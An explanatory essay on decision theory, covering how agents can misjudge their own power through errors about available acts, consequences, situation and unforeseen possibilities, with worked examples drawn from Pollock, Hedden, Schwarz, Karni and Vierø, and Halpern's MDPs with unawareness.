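# When an Agent Is Wrong About Its Own Power

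## What it means to be wrong about one's own power

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among acts based on what it expects each to cause, such as a person, a firm, a government, or a chess program. Its expectations rest on a model of the world that includes the agent itself, what it can do, and what effects its acts would have. This part of the model can be wrong like any other. An agent may believe that an act will change far more than it does, or that an act is harmless when its effects are far-reaching.

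Suppose an agent believes that pulling a lever will end the world, but the lever only sets off a charge that wrecks the empty building next door. Pulling the lever is a *world-ending plan*, meaning a plan that the agent expects to destroy everything it counts as the world. It is also a *bounded plan*, one whose real effects stop short of what the agent expects.

An agent's *reach* is the set of outcomes that its actions can make more or less likely. Its *believed reach* is the set of outcomes that its actions can make more or less likely according to its own model. $P(o \mid a)$ is the real probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs act $a$, and $Q(o \mid a)$ is the probability in the agent's model. For example, if a lever sticks one time in ten when pulled, and the agent knows this, then $P(\text{sticks} \mid \text{pull})$ and $Q(\text{sticks} \mid \text{pull})$ are both 0.1.

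| What happens on pulling the lever | Real probability (P) | Agent's probability (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The charge wrecks the building and nothing else | 0.9 | 0 |
| The world ends | 0 | 0.9 |

Under both P and Q, nothing happens if the agent leaves the lever alone. An outcome is within the agent's reach when its probability under P differs between at least two of the available acts, and within its believed reach when the same is true under Q. So the end of the world is within the agent's believed reach but outside its actual reach, and the reverse is true of the wrecked building. The agent has overestimated its power over one outcome and underestimated its power over the other. The point applies beyond this example because the probabilities under an act sum to one, so any probability Q wrongly adds to one outcome is taken from another. Calling the agent's belief about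 the lever an overestimate reflects how much larger the end of the world is than a wrecked building.

### Causal models, priors, policies and expected value

The agent gets Q from its *causal model*, its account of what would happen under each act it could take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, with variables for the gas level, the igniter, the flame, and the meat. Each variable that depends on others has an equation. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter, which is 1 when someone presses it and 0 otherwise, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. Acting on the system means setting one variable directly, removing the equation that normally determines it, and keeping the other equations. For example, someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match sets the flame directly. This changes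 how well the meat cooks but not the gas level, because effects run only forward through the equations.

The grill's equations leave out oxygen, so they hold only when there is enough of it, as there always is outdoors. In a sealed room without enough oxygen, they would still predict a flame, but the grill would not light. A cook there who had never heard of oxygen would overestimate what the igniter can do.

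A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it sees the relevant evidence. Our agent's prior probability that the lever is a doomsday device is close to 1. If it then finds that the wire runs only to the building next door, it should lower that probability by an amount that depends on how likely it thought such wiring would be if the device were real. A *policy* is a rule for which act to take after each history of observations. "Never pull" is a policy, and so is "trace the wire first, and pull only if it ends next door".

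To choose an act, the agent needs a way to weigh the values of possible outcomes by their probabilities. The standard method is to calculate the act's *expected value* (or expected utility, when the values represent preferences), which is the sum of each outcome's value $V(o)$ multiplied by its probability under the act.

$$EV(a) = \sum_o Q(o \mid a)\,V(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. The expected value of taking the umbrella is 5 and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

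Suppose the agent values the wrecked building at −10, the end of the world at −1,000 and nothing happening at 0. Pulling the lever is then worth −900 under the agent's model, but −9 under the real probabilities. If the agent is offered something worth between 9 and 900 to pull the lever, given in advance, it will refuse, even though accepting would leave it better off by its own values. An agent that *wanted* the world to end would make the opposite mistake with the same model, pulling the lever to get an outcome that the lever cannot produce.

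One might hope that any agent good at getting things done must have a Q close to P. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. They consider an agent that can pursue chains of up to $n$ sub-goals, and whose chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible agent. From the policy of such an agent alone they can extract an estimate of each transition probability $p$ in its environment, that is, the chance that a given act in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

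$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With chains of 101 sub-goals and $\delta = 0.1$, the error for a consequence with probability one half is at most about 0.07. For a consequence with probability one in a thousand, the bound is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so a very capable agent need not have learned about it at all. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other. This is reasonable for many tasks but not for levers of this sort, because the agent cannot return to earlier states after the world ends. General competence is therefore weak evidence that an agent is right about its rarest and most drastic effects.

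### Three places where the error can lie

Q has parts, and each of them can go wrong separately. Let $w$ range over the situations the agent might be in, and let $q(w)$ be the probability it gives to being in each. Then

$$Q(o \mid a) = \sum_w q(w)\,Q(o \mid a, w)$$

for every act $a$ in the list of acts that the agent believes it can perform. The agent can be mistaken about the list, about what follows from an act in a given situation, or about which situation it is in.

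The list is the agent's version of its *action set*, the acts available to it when it chooses. *From Language to Action* (2026) describes an overestimate, in which language models controlling a robot tried to grab a TV, which the environment's design does not allow, and had to report a failure. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) gives an example of an underestimate, in which a first-time player of a video game thinks the arrow keys are the only controls, when the game also responds to the player's eye movements through a webcam. Textbook decision theory excludes overestimates by assuming, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that the agent can do every act on the list in every state of the world. An underestimate is harder to notice, because an act missing from the list never receives an expected value, so the agent cannot choose it.

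The lever is a case of overestimating what follows from an act. In a real case, the planners of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, underestimated it. They expected 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014); Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the forecast at 6 to 7. The fallout made people severely ill on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the usual explanation, that the scientists did not realise how much their lithium deuteride fuel would add to the yield. However, the National Security Archive wrote in 2014 that exactly how and why they miscalculated remained classified. If the usual explanation is right, the designers' model included the correct variables, fuel and yield, but used the wrong equation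 to relate them.

For now, errors about the agent's situation have to be illustrated with invented examples. Suppose a power company trains its operators in a replica of its control room that looks exactly like the original but has switches that do nothing. An operator who mistakes the replica for the real room wrongly believes she can black out a city. Another, who thinks she is in the replica when she is in the real room, flips a switch to see what the dials do and causes a blackout. Both have a false *self-locating belief*, which is what philosophers call a belief about where, when or which individual one is in the world. Both may know the wiring of both rooms perfectly, so studying it further would not help them. This distinguishes their mistakes from errors about consequences, although each operator is also wrong about what the switch will do. An operator who thinks the two rooms equally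 likely should put the chance that the switch will cause a blackout at one half (if the real switch always works), and only evidence about which room she is in will change that estimate.

### Known and unknown unknowns

The mistakes about consequences discussed so far have all concerned probabilities, but an agent's model can also leave out a possibility entirely. The popular names for this difference come from a 2002 press briefing, where Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, distinguished known unknowns, the things we know we do not know, from unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". His book *Known and Unknown* gives the exact extent of Iran's nuclear weapons programme as an example of a known unknown.

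Rumsfeld first heard a variant of the phrase while serving on a commission on missile threats in the late 1990s. Its members worried that when some intelligence briefers lacked information about a possible activity, they concluded that it wasn't happening. This is a mistake about a known unknown, because the briefers knew of the possibility but in effect gave it a probability of zero.

An agent assigns no probability to an unknown unknown, not even a low one, because she has no representation of it. Steele and Stefánsson, in their short book *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this condition limited awareness. They define an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Other writers use the term *unawareness*, and some have formalized it. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a conservationist deciding whether to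 release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She assigns a probability of 0.9 to the moth eating the cactus. Suppose that getting rid of the cactus is worth 10 to her, a failed release −1, and carrying on as before 0. Releasing the moth has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.9, so she releases it.

It has not occurred to her that the moth might become a pest itself and eat native plants. If she had thought of this, given it a one in five chance and put the added harm at 50, the expected value would have dropped by 10, to −1.1, and she would not have released the moth. Her arithmetic was correct, but she included only the outcomes she had thought of. If she had given this outcome even a low probability, she could have raised it as evidence came in, but she had no probability for it to revise.

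An agent that is wrong about its own power can still make a choice that turns out well. The story is based on events in Australia in the 1920s, where the moth did eradicate the cactus, though other pest controls introduced there ended badly. Steele and Stefánsson point out that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the effect of burning coal on the climate played no part in the decision, which was arguably right all the same. Early industrialists who did burn coal could affect the atmosphere of the whole planet but did not believe they could.

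These cases are all underestimates, but unknown unknowns can also make an agent overestimate its power. The cook in the sealed room overestimates the igniter because the cook's model omits oxygen, and an agent that has never thought of safety catches will overestimate a lever that has one.

### Measuring reach in bits

Reach is a set of outcomes, which makes it awkward to say that one agent has more of it than another. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a number that comes close. They treat the path from an agent's actions to its later observations as a communication channel, in which the agent sends a message by acting and receives it by looking at what happened. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the agent's actions can carry into its later observations:

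$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action or sequence of actions, $S$ is what it observes afterwards, and $I(A;S)$ is the average number of bits that the observation reveals about the action. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions because the quantity measures what the agent could do rather than what it actually does.

A later survey, *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), shows that when each action has exactly one result, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable observations the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent has three switches and believes that each turns its own lamp on or off. It counts 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of light and calculates its empowerment as log₂ 8 = 3 bits. But the third switch has no lamp, so the agent can produce only 4 patterns, and its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. *Empowerment*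 allows for this kind of error by distinguishing an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own approximation of it, which depends on the quality of its world model.

Extra actions add nothing unless they lead to different observations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv write in a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, that an agent with a hundred actions and one perceived result has no control at all. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid can reach 61 cells in five moves, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. Adding a box that the agent can push raises the figure to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, since the agent can now also determine where the box ends up. If the agent cannot see the box, the figure is 5.93 everywhere, even though the agent can still push the box. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately exclude effects the agent cannot perceive. A neurosurgeon might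 notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, they write, but if you never perceive the result, you will never know that you have this control, and their measure does not count it. This is a serious limitation for the present subject, because an agent can still cause effects it cannot perceive, and it is especially likely to be wrong about them.

Another limitation of empowerment is that it counts how many results an agent can tell apart and bring about, but attaches no weight to what those results are. Suppose the lever never sticks, and count the end of the world as something the agent would notice. Pulling and not pulling then have two distinguishable results, which makes one bit. The wrecked building and the building left standing also make one bit, so the agent's estimate of its own empowerment is exactly right, even though it is wrong about the fate of the world.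 If the lever sticks one time in ten, both figures fall to about 0.76 bits and still agree.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes a related objection, that empowerment can be very large over things that matter to none of the goals a person might have. It contrasts empowerment with a measure of power based on how likely the person would be to attain each goal if they pursued it. Applied to each goal separately, this measure does expose the lever agent's error. With the lever that sticks one time in ten, the agent gives itself a 0.9 chance of ending the world if it tries, when the real chance is zero. But the error disappears again when the goals are combined into a single figure for the agent's power. Suppose there are two goals, ending the world and wrecking only the building.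 Their chances are 0.9 and 0 in the agent's model, and 0 and 0.9 in reality. The total is the same because the formula, by design, treats all goals alike.

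## Choosing when unsure what one can do

The expected-value formula accounts for what would follow if the agent performed an act, but not for the chance that the agent will choose the act and then be unable to do it. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, gives the example of someone who would rather go to the cinema than stay at home with a book. She can get there only by bus, and there is a 50% chance that the drivers are on strike. The expected value of going to the cinema is an average over only the outcomes in which she goes. The buses are running in all of them, so the possible strike does not lower it. An agent can rely on the formula only if it is certain to perform whatever it chooses, an assumption that Pollock calls *action omnipotence*.

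### Acts the agent may be unable to perform

Suppose act A is worth 100 if done, the agent has a 0.05 chance of managing it, and trying subtracts 10 whether or not it succeeds. Act B is worth 60, and the agent can certainly do it. The formula gives A the value it would have if done, 100 − 10 = 90, and so ranks it above B. But an agent that picks A can only attempt it, and the attempt is worth 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5 on average, which is 65 less than B. The agent chooses wrongly because the formula leaves out the 0.05 chance of success, even though that probability and all its others are correct.

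The formula can also wrongly count the agent's power as a reason for acting. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) imagines someone who thinks there is a small chance that they are paralysed, and who would hate to be. Nobody who is paralysed raises their arms, so the expected value of raising them leaves out the possibility of paralysis. Raising them therefore looks better than sitting still, even though wanting not to be paralysed is no reason to raise one's arms.

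Multiplying the value of A by the chance of success gives 0.05 × 90 = 4.5. B still wins, but the calculation is wrong because it discounts the cost of trying along with the prize. That cost arises even when the attempt fails, as in Pollock's example of a man who hurts his back failing to move a boulder with a pry bar. An agent whose only alternative was to do nothing, at a value of 0, would choose A and lose 5 on average. Practical decision analysts avoid this mistake by listing "try to do A" instead of "do A". Failure is then one of the possible consequences, as it was for the lever that sticks one time in ten.

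Pollock thinks this does not go far enough, because an agent cannot always try. Suppose someone shows you a wooden block, throws it into an incinerator and asks you to paint it red. Nothing you did would count as trying, because you believe the block is ash. That holds even if the burning was a trick and the block is safe. If the block did burn but you believe it is sitting in front of some paint sprayers, you can try to paint it by throwing their switch, though you will fail. On this view, an agent's beliefs about what it can do limit what it can try, even when those beliefs are false.

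Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, dispute the first half of this. They argue that a person can try to do something while believing success is impossible, and that anyone who tries to try thereby tries. If they are right, the burnt block is a bad example. But Pollock has another reason for doubt, which is that every decision comes before the act, if only by seconds. A commander who decides on an air strike may find that the enemy has destroyed the plane before he can use it, or he may be dead by then.

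Pollock's own repair therefore includes the chance of being able to try. It scores an act as

$$U(A) = Q(\text{can try } A)\,\big[EV(\text{try } A) - EV(\text{do nothing} \mid \text{can try } A)\big].$$

The subtraction removes what the agent would have received anyway. Suppose you receive 10 dollars whatever you do. Act A would certainly add another 10 if you tried it, but you have only an even chance of being able to try. Act B would certainly add 1. A is plainly better, but multiplying each act's total by the chance of being able to try it gives 10 for A and 11 for B. Using only what each act adds gives 5 for A and 1 for B.

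An act's value is measured against doing nothing in the cases where the agent could have tried the act, since being able to try may itself be good news. Pollock imagines someone with no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a 20-dollar bill. She considers holding the bill and turning it round, which she can try only if she has won. Turning the bill round seems to be worth almost 20 dollars compared with doing nothing on an average day, but it is worth nothing compared with doing nothing after winning.

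The formula looks contrived, but it has a simple meaning. Consider the policy "try A if you can, and otherwise do nothing", and let $c$ be the chance of being able to try. The policy's expected value is

$$c\,EV(\text{try } A) + (1-c)\,EV(\text{do nothing} \mid \text{cannot try } A).$$

Doing nothing in every case has the same second term, and its first term is $c\,EV(\text{do nothing} \mid \text{can try } A)$. Subtracting its expected value from that of the conditional policy gives Pollock's score. Ranking acts by that score therefore gives the same order as ranking these conditional policies by ordinary expected value. Pollock's explanation is that choosing an act is only ever adopting such a policy.

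In the running case, if the agent can certainly try, A scores −5. If 0.05 is instead the chance of getting to try at all, and success is then certain, A scores 0.05 × 90 = 4.5. B scores 60, so it is the better choice in both cases. But the calculation uses the agent's own probabilities, so an agent that can certainly try will choose A whenever it puts its chance of success above 0.7. If it wrongly puts that chance at 0.95, it will value A at 85 but get −5 on average. Pollock's repair therefore helps an agent that has been ignoring its doubts about its ability, but not one that is confidently wrong.

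### What counts as an option

Pollock leaves ordinary acts on the list of options and changes how the agent scores them. One could instead keep the usual formula and list only what the agent is sure it can do. *Options as mentalia* (2026) notes that there is little philosophical work on what belongs on the list. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) gives the example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for turning back, so an act does not belong on the list merely because the agent can do it.

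Jane's belief that she can ford the creek doesn't make fording it an option either, since she might believe this of a creek that would sweep her away. Hedden also rejects the view that her options are the things she *knows* she can do. Suppose Jane has a double with exactly her beliefs and desires. Both are confident that they can ford their creeks, but only Jane's can be forded. On that view, Jane would have an option that her double lacked, and neither could tell which of the two she was. Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions it can make now. Jane and her double can both decide to ford the creek, even though they may fail.

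In the case of A and B, if deciding on A reliably leads to an attempt, the decision is worth −5, the same as Pollock's score. The two approaches can give different results when a decision has effects of its own. Pollock had already considered treating decisions as options and rejected the idea for this reason. Deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife, he wrote, while running might excite her, so the effects of the decision are a poor guide to the merits of running. Hedden considers including these effects an advantage. His example is a churchgoer who believes that God punishes people who decide to skip church but forgives those who oversleep. Staying at home might look attractive if it were likely to result from oversleeping, but she cannot choose to oversleep by accident. Hedden seems right about the person who is choosing, since whatever she chooses, her choosing it will have its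 effects too.

Hedden's approach also covers agents that cannot rely on themselves to follow through. Suppose a professor is invited to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be best, and she is capable of both, but she believes that if she accepts she will put it off forever, which would be worse than declining. Hedden says she should decide to decline. The writing lies in the future, and she believes no decision she can make today will bring it about, so she has to predict her later conduct much as she would predict an event outside her control.

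Agents can be wrong about which decisions they can make. Koon (2020) argues in *Options Must Be External* that Hedden's requirements would leave everyone with no options. Hedden requires that an option be something the agent is able to do, and that any two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. But any agent could have a mental duplicate whom an unseen bus will kill in the next instant. Making a decision takes time, so the duplicate cannot make one and has no options. Under the second requirement, the agent would then have none either.

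Koon gives up the second requirement and accepts that options depend partly on the world outside the agent's mind, so nobody can be infallible about them. If so, there is little reason to restrict the list to decisions. Koon prefers detailed combinations of bodily movements, arguing that we often know better which simple movements we can make than which decisions we can make. Hedden later dropped a further requirement, that the agent must believe it can do whatever is on the list. Koon reports that Hedden could not find a way to deal with agents who believe they can do something but are not certain. For example, someone might correctly believe that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon, and still sensibly refuse because she might be wrong.

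Schwarz agrees with Hedden that an agent's options come before the act itself, but thinks that ordinary descriptions of decisions are still too uncertain and too coarse. A marksman chooses among thousands of slightly different ways to hold his rifle, and adjusts when the wind picks up. He could not describe these choices to himself, let alone be certain which one he was making. Nor is something an option just because the agent is certain she can do it under some description. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz gives the example of a doctor who has one drug that would relieve a patient's minor skin complaint and two others, one of which would cure it and one of which would kill the patient. She cannot tell the last two apart, but she knows that she can cure him, because one of the acts open to her is giving the cure. If "cure the patient" were among her options, it would easily come out best,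 yet she ought to give the drug that brings relief.

Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. Suppose a robot's left arm normally rises when its processor sends a signal down a red wire. The designer should give the robot a bare label as an option, say $X_2$, rather than "raise the left arm", which a wall might prevent. The red wire is set up to carry its signal whenever the robot selects $X_2$, but the label itself does not describe an arm movement or an electrical current. The robot's database contains separate beliefs about what tends to happen after $X_2$, such as the arm going up or pressing against the wall. Schwarz proposes thinking of human choice in the same way. The agent is always sure which labels it can select, since the model has no room for doubt about them. He calls the human equivalents "willings" and regards them as a useful fiction.

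If this works, the rival repair ensures that the list can't be wrong, but it turns every ordinary mistake about one's abilities into a mistake about consequences. The agent that overrates its chance of doing A now has the label $X_A$ and believes that A follows $X_A$ 95% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. It still values the attempt at 85, and the attempt is still worth −5.

The move is still useful, because the agent can revise its beliefs about consequences in light of evidence. Suppose the agent thinks it 90% likely that $X_A$ works 95% of the time and 10% likely that it works 5% of the time. Its overall estimate of success is 0.86, so it values the attempt at 76 and tries. A failure is 19 times as likely on the pessimistic hypothesis as on the optimistic one. After one failure, the estimate falls to 0.34 and the value of another attempt to 24, so the agent switches to B. Schwarz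 expects people and robots to learn most of what they know about their powers by issuing commands and watching what happens. This requires that the agent still be able to try something else after a failure.

Even so, Schwarz cannot rule out every mistake about the list. Suppose an agent suspects that a demon is reading its brain and will strike it down if it is about to decide to turn left. This is surely a reason against deciding to turn left. But if the demon is there, the decision never happens. The chance of the demon striking, given that the agent decides to turn left, is therefore zero, and the expected value of that decision does not reflect the danger. The same problem arose for the trip to the cinema in the bus strike example. Schwarz notices the difficulty and is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, which amounts to assuming action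 omnipotence for decisions. Such interference with decisions is rare, so the assumption is much safer for them than it was for trips that depend on a bus.

### Possibilities the agent has not thought of

So far the agent has known what might happen. In standard Bayesian learning, evidence eliminates some possibilities and the agent scales up the probabilities of the rest. A possibility with probability zero stays at zero, and one the agent has never thought of has no probability to scale. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for the opposite process, *awareness growth*, in which the agent becomes aware of a new possibility.

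Their historical examples show how varied the discoveries can be. Columbus was looking for a sea route to India and could not have listed a new continent among the possible results of his voyage. When Enrico Fermi produced the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, people gained a new act with familiar results, electricity and explosions. Sometimes only the connection between a familiar act and a familiar result is new. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away from the patients, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors did not know how people caught the disease, so it did not occur to them that they were helping to spread it.

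Karni and Vierø build the agent's picture of the world out of its acts and their consequences. A state of the world specifies what each act would lead to, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states, and a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9. They then make assumptions about how preferences carry over from the smaller picture to the larger one. For instance, the agent's ranking of lotteries with known odds must not depend on which acts it is aware of. It follows that new possibilities take their probability from the old ones in proportion. If $Q$ is the agent's probability before the discovery and $Q'$ afterwards, then

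$$\frac{Q'(E)}{Q'(F)} = \frac{Q(E)}{Q(F)}$$

for any two old possibilities $E$ and $F$ that the agent had not ruled out.

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.75 to the lever being harmless and 0.25 to its ending the world. The agent then realizes that the lever might devastate only the region, and assigns this a probability of 0.2. The other two probabilities must now add up to 0.8 and keep their ratio of three to one, so they become 0.6 and 0.2. If the agent later rules out regional damage, ordinary Bayesian updating returns them to 0.75 and 0.25, which explains the theory's name.

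Thinking of a new way for things to go badly can make the lever look less dangerous to the agent. Suppose the end of the world is worth −1,000, regional damage −100 and a harmless pull 0. Pulling the lever was worth −250 before the agent thought of regional damage and is worth −200 − 20 = −220 afterward. The value rises because part of the new outcome's probability comes from the end of the world, and it would rise with any new outcome better than −250. An agent that can imagine only harmlessness and total destruction will tend to become bolder as it thinks of the disasters in between. How much bolder depends on the probability it gives each new outcome, here 0.2, which the rule leaves up to the agent.

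Steele and Stefánsson object that thinking of a new possibility can properly change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner entering your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would work late, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not crossed your mind. It is reasonable to become less confident that they are having an affair relative to the possibility that they are just good friends, although you had already considered both.

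The same thing can happen with the lever. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 30 to 1 that the lever is harmless, then sees a fence around the whole valley. It thinks such a fence would certainly be there if the lever could end the world, and would have a one in ten chance of being there otherwise. This lowers the odds to 3 to 1, which is a 0.25 probability that the lever can end the world. The agent then realises that farmers might have put the fence up to keep sheep in, and raises the chance of seeing a fence around a harmless lever from one in ten to one in two. The odds become 15 to 1, and the probability that the lever can end the world drops to about 0.06.

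A defender of the rule could reply that the agent has done two things at once, thinking of sheep and correcting its estimate of how likely the fence was. Only the first is awareness growth, and the rule need not cover the second. Steele and Stefánsson answer that there is no general way to separate the two, because a new possibility may change what the agent's old evidence supports. They accept that the rule is compelling in the restricted settings its advocates describe, but deny that rationality requires it in general. Their view seems right, and it matters most for agents whose fears rest on indirect signs, since any of those signs may have an innocent explanation they have not thought of.

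The philosopher Chloé de Canson denies that Bayesians need a special rule. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) she defends the orthodox theory, in which an agent can have a catch-all proposition covering everything it has not specifically thought of. The agent with the lever might have started with probabilities of 0.6 for harmless, 0.2 for the end of the world and 0.2 for something else. When it thinks of regional damage, it divides the 0.2 for something else, perhaps into 0.15 for regional damage and 0.05 for whatever remains. This makes its list of possibilities more detailed, but the original list already covered every possibility, including regional damage.

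Critics have thought catch-alls defective, partly because it is hard to say how likely a given piece of evidence would be if "something else" were true. De Canson argues that this does not refute the orthodox account. Either way, an agent must give a catch-all a probability above zero in advance to benefit from it. An agent that is certain its list is complete gives the catch-all a probability of zero, so it is no better off than an agent without a catch-all.

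### Expecting the unforeseen

Karni and Vierø noticed a related weakness in their own theory. Each time its agents discover that their picture of the world was incomplete, they treat the new picture as complete. A second model, in *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014), adds a consequence that means "none of the above". The agent assigns this consequence a probability and a utility. The utility expresses how the agent feels about encountering something it cannot currently imagine, so it is low for a fearful agent and high for an excited one.

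Their example is a choice between two medicines, one long in use and the other newly approved and more effective in tests. Each may succeed, fail, or have some long-term effect that nobody has foreseen. The two medicines and three results make nine states, of which the agent can fully describe only four. To see how the model works, let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and call the utility of the unforeseen $u$. Suppose the old medicine succeeds with probability 0.7 and has an unforeseen effect with probability 0.01, while for the new one these figures are 0.8 and 0.1. Their expected values are then

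$$0.7 + 0.01u \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 + 0.1u.$$

The agent should stay with the old medicine if $u$ is below about −1.1, that is, if it considers unforeseen effects worse than failure by slightly more than success is better than failure. An agent that had never considered unforeseen effects would find the new medicine more successful and take it.

If the two medicines were equally likely to have unforeseen effects, the terms in $u$ would cancel and the agent's fear would make no difference. Fear of the unknown therefore counts only against acts that are more likely than the alternatives to have unforeseen effects. It is not in itself a reason to leave things as they are, because doing so may have unforeseen effects too.

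The utility of the unknown is harder to interpret than other utilities because the agent cannot say what outcome it applies to. Karni and Vierø want every preference in the model to correspond to a choice that someone could offer the agent. A bet that pays "whatever unforeseen thing turns up" can be settled only if something does turn up, so they allow such a payment only in states where a discovery takes place. This makes $u$ measurable from the agent's choices, but $u$ describes the agent's attitude toward the unforeseen and does not measure how bad it will be.

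Discoveries may also change how much the agent expects remains undiscovered. When explorers mapped a new part of the Earth, less of it was left to find. The discovery of the structure of DNA answered some questions but raised many more, and people could reasonably conclude that they were more ignorant than they had supposed. In Karni and Vierø's second model, a discovery can either lower or raise the agent's expectation of further discoveries. When the agent assigns zero probability to "none of the above", its beliefs change as they do in the first model.

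### Acts the agent has not discovered

An agent may also be unaware of some of its own acts, like the video-game player who did not know that the game responded to eye movements. Halpern and colleagues study this problem using Markov decision processes, a standard model of acting step by step. Such a process has a set of states and a set of acts. Each act in each state leads to various next states with fixed probabilities, and each step brings a reward. The agent aims for a policy with a high average reward.

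In their version, the agent starts out aware of only some of the acts and has one special move, *explore*. Exploring leaves the state as it is but may reveal an act the agent was not aware of. The agent must realise that it may be missing something, or it has no reason to explore. What it can learn depends on the discovery probability $D(j,t)$, the chance that the $t$-th exploration in a state succeeds when there are $j$ acts left to find and all earlier explorations there have failed. This probability rises with $t$ for someone looking for the power button on a new phone, because fewer places are left to look. It falls for someone searching for a proof, since long failure suggests that no proof exists. It stays constant for random search.

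Take the case of one missing act, and suppose that $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)^2$. The chance that the first exploration fails is 3/4, that the second fails is 8/9, and so on. Multiplying these together, Halpern and colleagues show that the chance of having found nothing after $T$ explorations is

$$\frac{T+2}{2(T+1)}.$$

The probability that the agent has not found the missing act is 0.55 after 10 explorations and 0.505 after 100, and it never falls below one half, however long the agent explores. This holds even if the agent knows that exactly one act is missing and what reward it would bring. A mathematician may be in this position, knowing what a proof would be worth without having found it.

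In general, whether the agent can learn to act nearly optimally depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities, $D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + \dots$. If no exploration is certain to succeed and the sum is finite, there are problems in which no method of learning gets close to the best possible reward. If the sum is infinite, the agent can learn to do nearly as well as if it had known all the acts from the start. How long this takes depends on how fast the sum grows. When the sum over the first $T$ explorations grows at least as fast as the logarithm of $T$, the time needed is polynomial, meaning it rises no faster than some fixed power of the quantities that make the problem hard. When the sum grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of $T$, the time can be exponential.

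The following cases, each with one act to find, show how large the differences are.

| Chance of discovery | Chance of having found nothing after T explorations | Explorations for a 99% chance of finding the act |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 every time | 0.9ᵀ | 44 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(T + 1) | 99 |
| Falling slightly faster than 1/(t + 1) | 1/(1 + ln(1 + T)) | About 10⁴³ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)) | Never reached |

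In the third case, the agent will eventually find the act, but the search would take too long to be practical. The result is more encouraging when the agent can search a finite space at random. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a helicopter. An engineer can divide the possible control inputs into a finite number of combinations, which makes the chance of finding a useful one constant and lets the agent learn in polynomial time. They conclude that if a robot's discovery probabilities are too low, its designers should work out the actions themselves.

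Their learning method, URMAX, extends an earlier one called RMAX. Until the agent has tried an act in a state often enough, RMAX treats the act as if it led to the highest possible reward, which encourages the agent to try it. URMAX treats exploring the same way, but limits how often the agent explores in each state. With $N$ states and an accepted risk of failure $\delta$, the agent stops when the discovery probabilities for its explorations in that state add up to $\ln(4N/\delta)$. For 100 states, a risk of 5% and a discovery probability of 0.1, that means 90 explorations per state. The agent does not need to know how many states or acts there are. It starts with small guesses, raises them over time, and begins again whenever it finds more than it had guessed.

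But it does need the discovery probabilities, which Halpern and colleagues treat as the agent's own subjective estimates. Suppose the agent believes that each exploration has a 0.1 chance of finding a missing act, when the true chance on exploration $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$. It explores 90 times, finds nothing and stops. By its own estimate, the chance of missing an existing act was less than one in ten thousand. The real chance was slightly more than one half. The guarantee that the agent will learn everything it can do therefore depends on the agent already having accurate estimates of the discovery probabilities.

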